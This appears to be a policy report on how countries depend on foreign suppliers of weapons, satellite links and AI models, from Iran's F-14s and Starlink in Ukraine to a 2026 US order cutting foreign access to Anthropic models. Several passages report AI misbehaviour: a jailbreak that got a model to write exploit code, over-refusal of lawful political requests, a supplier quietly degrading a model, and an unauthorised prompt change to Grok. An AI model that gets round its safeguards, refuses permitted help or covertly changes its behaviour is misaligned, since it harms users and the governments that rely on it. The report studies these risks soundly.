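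Iran nevertheless flew the F-14 throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, agents bought parts from dealers abroad, and Iranian workshops learned to make some parts themselves. When the jet's long-range missiles ran short, engineers adapted a ground-launched American missile to replace them. Western analysts in the mid-1980s estimated that fewer than twenty F-14s could fly, though Iranian pilots later described a larger force. After the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the American government shredded most of them to keep the parts from reaching Iran. A few Iranian F-14s were still in service in June 2025, when Israel released video of its strikes on some of them.

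An F-35 owner probably couldn't repeat this. Unlike the F-14, the F-35 depends on a foreign computer network and regular data files, and its skin needs a stealth coating. According to TWZ, smuggling F-35 parts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because even the smallest ones have to be so precise.

### Britain's Trident missiles

Britain is completely free to fire its nuclear weapons but relies heavily on American support for them. They consist of Trident missiles on four submarines, one of which is always at sea. Only the prime minister can authorise their use, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2025). A naval officer quoted in The Economist's *British nukes are utterly reliant on America* (2026) said that a crew could fire "completely independently" of the United States, without even using GPS to navigate.

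Britain leases its nuclear missiles from a shared pool in the US state of Georgia, where they return for maintenance every few years. It designs its own warheads, basing them closely on American ones, and buys American shells to protect them as they re-enter the atmosphere. The United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons between 2020 and 2023. The two countries extended the underlying treaty indefinitely in 2024, but Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) warns that Washington could still ignore it or threaten to.

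Estimates of how long Trident would last without American help differ enormously:

- The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, gave it "months rather than years" in 2014, in a passage that survives in a news story archived by News Sniffer.
- The Economist thinks Britain could hold on to one boatload of missiles at sea and another in reserve, which might buy a few years.
- UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* expects several years, perhaps a decade or more.

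The shortest estimate of Trident's lifespan seems too pessimistic for the missiles alone, since they normally go years between overhauls. It is more plausible for the whole system, which also needs a steady supply of American components. A fully British replacement would take 15 to 25 years and cost up to £120 billion, according to an analysis described in Forces News' *NATO faces risk nuclear gap if US support wanes*. Britain might therefore have no nuclear force for several years, even if the most hopeful estimate is right.

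The United States would also lose from a break with Britain. Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment writes in Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026) that British scientists check and improve the work of American weapons laboratories. After a break, Britain would probably restrict American use of bases such as Fairford and Diego Garcia, which played important roles in the 2026 war with Iran. Being able to restrict these bases gives Britain the kind of bargaining power that client states get from a useful location.

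The rest of the Royal Navy is no more self-sufficient. *Dependence by design* (2026) tested it against nine requirements and identified 51 kinds of American support it relies on. Without that support, it could not meet any of the nine requirements.

### The American pause in Ukraine, March 2025

A patron can withdraw support in the middle of a war, as the United States did with Ukraine in 2025. On 28 February President Donald Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. The Trump administration suspended arms deliveries on 3 March and restricted intelligence sharing on 5 March. It restored both after talks in Jeddah on 11 March, where Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk* (2025).

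The arms suspension covered more than $1 billion in weapons and ammunition. In Al Jazeera's *How will US pause on intelligence sharing affect Ukraine?*, political scientist Mikhail Alexseev said Ukraine would not seriously feel the suspension for at least two months, whereas the loss of intelligence would hurt immediately. A Ukrainian officer fighting in Russia's Kursk region told the Daily Herald that his last American coordinate for a long-range drone strike had arrived on 3 March, two days before the official cut-off.

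Ukraine's American HIMARS rocket launchers still worked, but their crews had fewer fresh targets to aim at. TWZ's *Ukraine Feeling Impact Of U.S. Arms, Intel Pause* (2025) reports that Washington also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a portal for commercial satellite images that the US government had bought. Ukraine still received France's own intelligence, and Washington could not cut off the radar images that Ukrainians had crowdfunded from the Finnish company ICEYE.

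Russian forces retook about 110 square miles of Kursk between the White House quarrel and the Jeddah talks, roughly two fifths of what Ukraine still held there by the Washington Examiner's figures. Ukraine had already been losing ground in Kursk for months, so the pause was not the only cause. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said that "correlation is not causation", but he was fairly confident that the pause had sped up the Ukrainian withdrawal.

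### Who switched off Starlink?

At first, the decision in Ukraine's dispute over Starlink lay with a businessman, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the satellite internet service. On the night of 16 September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats, steered through Starlink, to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their connection before they arrived, and there are conflicting accounts of why.

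| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, in his first version | Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. |
| Isaacson, after a correction in September 2023 | Coverage near Crimea was never on. The Ukrainians thought it was, asked Musk to enable it, and he refused. |
| Musk | Coverage was never on, and American sanctions prevented him from enabling it without government approval. He would have obeyed an order from the president. |
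| Ukrainian participants | The link worked until the boats were 70 kilometres from their target, and then Musk switched it off. |

Snopes (2023) traces Isaacson's and Musk's versions, and Euromaidan Press' *UP* relays the Ukrainian one. The participants' description fits either a shutdown or an existing coverage boundary, since a boat crossing such a boundary would also lose its signal suddenly. They could see that the link had gone but not what SpaceX's engineers had done. Either way, Musk decided against helping the attack. Ukraine modified the boats and struck the fleet on 29 October. Later versions of the boats had up to three independent communication channels.

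The evidence is stronger for a deliberate shutdown two weeks after the failed attack. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk ordered coverage cut in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was advancing. The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the investigation. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, drones lost contact, and a Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

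By 2026 the White House was apparently using Starlink as leverage over Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had come to rely on the service to hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front (Kuragina, *Tethered to Starlink*, 2026). On the night of 14 October, during another quarrel between Trump and Zelensky, SpaceX restricted the service without warning at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones lost their connection above 160 kilometres an hour, and that the next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 before rising again.

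Washington never officially confirmed the restrictions, and it is unclear whether they have ended. On 15 October, Ukrainian defence ministry sources said service had fully resumed (Meduza, *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes*, 2026). Eight days later, defence officials contradicted Trump's claim that the restrictions were over (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims*, 2026). A speed limit is more precise than a shutdown because it can stop drones in flight while leaving stationary headquarters connected.

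### From minutes to decades

A weapon's owner is most exposed after the weapon fails and before a substitute is ready. The table compares the time until failure with the time until a substitute is ready. Its figures for the F-35 and AI models are estimates based on how those systems work.

| Capability | How long it lasts without the supplier | How long a substitute takes |
|---|---|---|
| AI model in the supplier's cloud | Seconds to minutes | Hours if a rival model can do the job, months if engineers have to rebuild and retest the system |
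| Starlink connection | Minutes | About six weeks for Ukraine's drone boats, far longer for a whole army |
| American targeting intelligence | Hours to days, because targets move | Days for partial help from allies, years for new satellites |
| American arms deliveries | About two months for Ukraine in 2025 | Months to years, depending on the weapon |
| F-35 | Days to months at full capability, perhaps a few years for part of the fleet | About a decade for Britain |
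| Trident | Months to more than a decade | 15 to 25 years |
| Iran's F-14 | More than four decades, in shrinking numbers | Iran never built an equal |
| Downloaded AI model | Years, as long as the owner has working chips | Hours, if a better model is available to download |

A cloud-hosted model creates the same kind of dependence as Starlink. The supplier runs it on its own machines and can cut off access at any time, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows the model down or quietly substitutes a weaker one. The customer might not notice, and the supplier could deny it. The Starlink speed limit was a similar restriction, but Ukrainian drone crews noticed it at once.

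A downloaded model is closer to the F-14, but it doesn't wear out and its owner can copy it for almost nothing, so the only spare parts it needs are chips. Its knowledge gets old, much like an F-35's mission data, but the owner can give it new documents or train it further without anyone's permission. It also falls behind newer models, which matters a great deal for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the latest one, but much less for translating tax forms.

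A government can therefore reduce its exposure and still use the best cloud models by keeping a downloaded model running on its own chips as a reserve. The reserve has to be ready in advance. Ukraine had six weeks to modify its drone boats because it could choose when to attack again, but a hospital or an air defence centre could not wait that long.

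## When Washington cut off foreign access to AI models

Foreign users lost access to Anthropic's two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, three days after the models were released. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted eighteen days. In the months that followed, the White House also began to influence who could use new American models and when, mostly through requests rather than orders.

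### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. It is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that used it for cyber defence, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, which the public could use, had extra safeguards against being used for hacking. American and British government testers had tried to break these safeguards before the release.

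The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect immediately and covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. He did not explain what had led to this fear, but threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. Officials separately told Anthropic that they knew of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards.

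Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the alarm to researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, this jailbreak gave Chinese intelligence nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The administration complained that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

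On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused more harmless requests as well.

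Lutnick ended his letter, which the law firm Spencer Fane quotes, by reserving the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign customers therefore regained access to the model on terms that Anthropic and the US government had agreed.

### Why it hit allies and Americans alike

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that restricts exports to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against all foreigners.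 The order distinguished only between Americans and foreigners, so it put a British bank in the same category as a Russian spy agency. An order limited to the listed countries would have fitted the regulation better.

Americans lost access because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have had to check the nationality of every user, including people using an employer's account, because blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many requests come from automated agents and companies' internal tools, which makes it harder to know whose request it is.

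The order's legality is doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The government's best argument involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the order.

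### Trusted partners and voluntary requests

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the sidelines, delegates and Lutnick discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the cutoff, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Later that month, Lutnick used the phrase for the approved American organisations instead. French President Emmanuel Macron said he had pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. Even before the cutoff, no European bank had Mythos, although experts feared that attackers might use it against banks.

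Meanwhile the White House was building a system for reviewing new models. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). But on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch only on 8 July. The White House then began approving the partner lists for both companies' cybersecurity programmes, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Officials described participation as voluntary.

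The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Anthropic's treatment was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the timing supports its argument, since OpenAI gave way two weeks after the order against its main competitor. The government finished a more detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

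### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

The British government already had an arrangement of this kind. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests new models before release because the leading companies have agreed to let it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the purpose was to secure American systems first, and explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

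The request lasted only a few weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request. The White House did not immediately comment, and the reports give no reason for the reversal. The institute had expertise useful to the companies, but no legal power to make them provide access to their models.

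### The November rule on rented chips

American rules already restricted the shipment of advanced chips to certain countries, but buyers there could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 15 November the Commerce Department extended its controls to such rentals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Washington may therefore have a say over who uses data centres with American chips in other countries. Unlike the June letter, the rule is aimed at customers from restricted countries rather than at the host, and it is a published regulation that companies can read and plan for.

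### The prosecutor's email

Many Europeans had begun to worry about American control of software a year earlier, because of a dispute at the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorised sanctions against the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and applied them to its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the person named. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

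Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected but said it had never suspended its services to the court. The disagreement matters because losing one account is far less serious than losing the systems that store a court's evidence. Even so, the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

Khan's case is better evidence of coercion than the Fable cutoff, though it affected far fewer people. The US government punished a particular official for his work at an international court, and an American company's service stopped as a result. In the June 2026 cutoff, the government named no foreign official and made no public demand of any foreign government.

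### Coercion or clumsiness?

Some European lawmakers called the June order proof of an American "kill switch". Nick Reiners (2026) disagrees in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He describes the order as a hasty response to a supposed jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without shutting down its most profitable companies.

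The details of the June order mostly support him. It hurt American customers as well as foreign ones. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). If the administration had a political target, it was more likely Anthropic than Europe. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

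Reiners is less convincing about the future. The government had tools besides export controls, since two weeks later it got OpenAI to restrict a model simply by asking. The day after his article appeared, the White House apparently used Starlink to pressure Ukraine. Ukraine is not a treaty ally and Starlink is not an AI model, but the episode makes it harder to believe that Washington would never use an American company's service as leverage.

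Allies also have to plan for cutoffs not meant as coercion, since a careless cutoff can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

### The guarantee the EU did not get

In June, Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, warned that limits on access would feed fears of technology that outsiders could switch on and off (Dinzeo 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). He then went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance. According to Reiners, Viola mainly wanted guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal promise of it. The EU did get informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips.

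Reiners thinks a guarantee would serve American interests, since doubts about access make Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper and in his view perform comparably, more attractive. But the Commerce Department had just recalled a model it considered dangerous, and was unlikely to promise never to do so again. A promise from the same officials would also have given little assurance if they could withdraw it by letter. A minimum notice period, like the one in Japan's 1960 security treaty, might have been easier to agree on. Even a few weeks' notice would let many users switch to another model.

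### Helberg and Valtonen on self-reliance

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, thinks countries should stop trying to build their own AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments each funding a national cloud and a national model. They would all copy last year's technology, in markets too small to support even one of them, while American companies invented the next generation. He wants each country to specialise and rely on trusted partners for the rest. He points out, for example, that the United States bought its 5G network equipment from allies instead of building its own, and concentrated on software.

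This is a good argument against forty copies of the same model, but it doesn't address the risk of losing access, and Helberg never mentions the June cutoff. His example also supports the other side. American phone companies could choose among Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, and Washington had shut out Huawei because it did not trust a Chinese supplier. The United States was comfortable with foreign equipment because it had several friendly sellers and enough power to deter them from cutting it off.

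Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, proposed a middle course in a 2026 speech at Chatham House. Finland keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medicine so that nobody can narrow its choices in a crisis. Valtonen, in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, argued that Europe should treat computing power in the same way, as a matter of "security of supply". She acknowledged that nobody can store computing like grain, because machines age and need power, networks and skilled people. European countries would instead do four things with close allies:

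- identify the systems they cannot do without
- agree which of them must keep running in a crisis
- build computing capacity that works across borders
- test these arrangements in advance

Valtonen did not propose that Europe race to build frontier AI, and noted that Meta was spending about $125 billion on chips in 2026 and still struggling to catch up. She also cautioned against overestimating the risk of a cutoff, since suppliers who face competition have good reason to avoid one. Her plan would work well against an interruption like the one in June if Europe also had models it could run on the reserved machines, but it would not give Europe the newest American model during a long dispute.

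Valtonen began by describing a fourteen-year-old boy who speaks kindly to ChatGPT in case machines become cleverer than people. She said that Europe had also been "very polite lately" to its suppliers, and that politeness is harmful when it really means dependence. She did not mention Finlandization, but Finns who remember the 1970s would recognise the problem.

### The six questions in 2026

| Question | An American ally such as Britain or Germany |
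|---|---|
| Who controls defence? | The ally commands its own forces, but Washington can decide whether it gets the best American models for cyber defence. |
| Who controls foreign policy? | The ally does. Washington made no public demand for a change of policy in exchange for restoring the models. |
| Who controls domestic government? | The ally's voters do, although Washington briefly kept a British agency from testing new models. |
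| Who controls the economy and technology? | The ally runs its own economy, but Washington can withdraw the newest American models within hours. |
| Who controls public speech? | The ally's citizens do. European politicians criticised the cutoff openly. |
| Who controls the way out? | The ally does. It can change suppliers, but this takes time and money and may mean using a weaker model. |

These answers describe a client state with a lot of freedom, and the closest historical case is Cold War Japan. Japan governed itself but had only minutes' warning of President Nixon's opening to China in 1971, while foreign users of Fable 5 had no warning before losing access.

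Washington's control of access also partly resembles British paramountcy in India. Britain claimed the final say over the princes' telegraph lines and refused to define the limits of its rights. The White House likewise has not published its framework for new models, and Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind. Brookings warns that a country in this position may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control of essential systems. The comparison is limited because no prince could hire another telegraph company, whereas a German ministry can download a French or Chinese model. The June order also determined only whether foreigners could use a model, not how a model they can still use might influence them.

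The American companies came closest to Finlandization. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers, although the US government presented its review process as voluntary. Finnish editors usually complied before anyone asked. The AI companies would be doing the same if they stopped offering new models to foreign testers before the White House asked them to.

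## Governing with another country's AI systems

A foreign AI model can influence a government even if nobody cuts off access to it. Suppose a ministry uses one to draft letters, rank grant applications and summarise policy options. A company abroad decides what the model is trained on, which requests it refuses and when a new version replaces it. The minister still signs every decision, but the model has already affected which options reached the minister and how the summary described them.

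### Where officials already use foreign models

Japan opened an internal AI platform called GENAI to about 100,000 government employees on 29 May 2026 and plans to extend it to 180,000, according to the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project* (2026). eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* reports that in July the platform offered Amazon's Nova Lite and several of Anthropic's Claude models. Officials use GENAI to research laws and draft ministers' answers in parliament. The disaster minister said his staff generate a draft and check its facts before he approves it, according to Digital Today's *Japan disaster minister reveals use of closed network AI Gennai*.

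Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, faced criticism in August 2025 for regularly asking ChatGPT and similar tools for second opinions, as The Guardian (2025) reported. Britain has used a tool built on American models to sort public responses to government consultations. Albania announced in September 2025 that Diella, an AI system developed with Microsoft, would help judge public tenders.

A prime minister can easily ignore a second opinion from an AI system. A tool that sorts responses has more influence, because ministers may never read the responses it grouped together. Human review helps less than it seems to, because checking a draft's facts will catch false statements but won't reveal an argument that the model left out. A fictional scenario by the Dutch institute Clingendael describes a Netherlands of 2029 in which "human oversight becomes decorative". Oversight is already close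 to that when the reviewer sees only the finished draft.

### Political framing from training

For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Chinese models writing in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models writing in English did. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. A model's judgements also changed with the language of the question.

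The gap is widest on subjects that the Chinese government censors. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other five refused less than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

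In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful political activity, such as organising a petition, and isolated the effect of location by setting otherwise identical versions in China, a foreign democracy and an invented location. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the English requests set in China and 24 percent of those set in the foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. The Chinese models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them state an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap between the two settings shrank to about 20 percentage points, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing.

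China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and 611 services had completed compulsory registration by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The state openly controls what Chinese companies may offer at home. But neither experiment proves that these rules caused the refusals, because censored training text or a company's own caution could produce similar results. They also don't show that Beijing is trying to steer foreign ministries. A foreign ministry using a Chinese model to prepare a briefing on Taiwan might notice the restrictions, but a transport ministry using one to plan bus routes probably never would.

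Buying an American AI system doesn't necessarily protect a ministry from Chinese state influence. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web pages that developers use for training. About 1.6 percent of the pages shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then gave a small American open-weight model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of cases. The effect spread to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

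Waight and colleagues also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in different languages. For GPT-3.5, human judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mainly within their borders, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free. The researchers think governments' influence on the models has so far been unintentional, though governments now have a reason to seek it.

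*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple national bias. It tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests to gain power or take it from someone else, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds, and swapped the nationalities of the people involved. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. The effect was small. When the experiment set the American side against the Chinese side, average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

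The two sets of results are compatible. Chinese models differ sharply on politics inside China, but this doesn't mean they favour China in every dispute.

The American government also tries to influence models' politics. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". If a company changes its general model to win federal contracts, ministries abroad that use it get the changed version too, but it is unclear how often this has happened.

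### Whether AI advice changes decisions

In a 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, about 300 Americans discussed political questions with a model that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or was neutral. They divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to it. Their choices moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own party's views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) notes that knowing about AI protected people only weakly, and recognising the bias hardly helped. An explicit warning may work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an American survey experiment, which ended in January 2026, in which people who read beforehand that the model was biased were harder to persuade.

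Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. They found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on how its developer later trained and instructed it than on its size. The most persuasive models packed their answers with information but were often less accurate.

None of these experiments tested civil servants working on real cases. Officials have colleagues, legal duties and time to reconsider, so they may be harder to influence than paid volunteers. But they also make far more decisions. A biased ranking that changed the result in 1 percent of 200,000 benefit cases a year would affect 2,000 people, and no caseworker would see enough of them to notice a pattern.

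### Updates without notice

A supplier can change a model's behaviour without asking the governments that use it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports how several systems responded to questions about social issues in tests run from July to September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the questions, and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2 percent. A ministry that upgraded would have unintentionally adopted a different standard for which questions were too sensitive to answer.

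Those were two separately named models, so customers could see that something had changed. A change to a model's standing instructions is harder to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the answers were absurd, but a slight change in how a model ranked asylum claims could go unnoticed for months. A contract can require the supplier to keep one version running, though usually only until the supplier retires it.

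### Who can read the prompts

The questions a ministry asks an AI model can reveal its plans before it has told anyone. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" under a valid American legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. A data centre in Frankfurt therefore gives a German ministry little legal protection from such orders if an American company controls the machines.

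The act mainly serves criminal investigations, and investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages. It gives providers a specific right to challenge an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

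Intelligence collection is probably a greater concern for a foreign ministry. In 2008 Congress gave American agencies a separate power to make providers help them monitor foreigners abroad, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist the country's intelligence agencies. Encryption protects prompts less well than stored files, because the machine running the model normally has to decrypt the prompt. Japan runs GENAI in a closed government network, and Apolitical's *GENAI Japan's government built AI platform for its civil service* describes this as a way to protect confidential material. The closed network keeps outsiders out, but the CLOUD Act could still apply if an American company controlled the computers behind it.

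### Lost skills and scarce capacity

Officials who stop drafting and analysing for themselves may lose the ability to judge a model's output. The best evidence comes from medicine. At four Polish clinics, doctors found growths in 28 percent of bowel examinations before AI was introduced to help detect them, and in 22 percent of the examinations they later did without it. That 2025 study was observational, so changes in the doctors' workload or patients may have contributed to the drop. Drafting a law is a very different task, but a ministry that trained no new drafters for ten years would have nobody to do the work if it lost the model.

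A supplier can also decide which customers get scarce computing first. The Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL's *LLM Japan region availability guide 2026* found that customers could keep the processing of Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 within the United States, Europe or Australia, but not within Japan. Japanese customers who wanted processing in Japan had to use the previous generation of models. This may have been an ordinary commercial decision, but it made them choose between the best model and control over where their data went.

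In an emergency, the supplier's government could decide which customers are served first. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. The government used it to speed up American vaccine production in 2021, while an Indian vaccine maker complained that it could not get American supplies. If the government did the same with AI computing during a war, US allies could lose capacity when they needed it most.

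### A Resident without an office

Governing with another country's AI systems most resembles British indirect rule in that advice is hard to reject. British Residents governed Indian princely states through advice, and in Egypt, under the Granville doctrine, a minister who refused important British advice lost his post. An AI supplier cannot dismiss a minister, but a ministry that rejects a model's advice has to do the work again with fewer experienced staff and may have to explain the delay.

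A prince also knew who was advising him, so he could argue with the Resident, complain to the viceroy or try to work out what Britain wanted. A model's bias may come from a regulator's rule, an engineer's choice or millions of web pages, and its supplier may not know which. The bias could therefore favour a foreign government without anyone intending it, and the ministry would have nobody to negotiate with.

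Each Resident worked at a particular court, but thousands of officials in many countries may use the same model. This makes crude manipulation riskier for the supplier, which could lose customers everywhere if it were caught once. One unnoticed error could also affect many governments at once. Competition is the ministry's main advantage, since officials can put the same question to a second company's model.

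### How choice narrows

According to the Brookings argument of September 2026, a country could lose that advantage while keeping its legal sovereignty. A government adopts a foreign system because it works well. Its data then accumulates in the supplier's formats, its staff learn the supplier's tools, and citizens come to rely on the service. Each change makes switching more expensive and politically harder. Parliament keeps all its legal powers, but eventually no minister wants to use them because doing so would interrupt hospitals or tax offices.

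Brookings also reports pressure on countries not to build alternatives. According to Reuters, the State Department drafted a letter telling countries that joining Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would ever send the letter.

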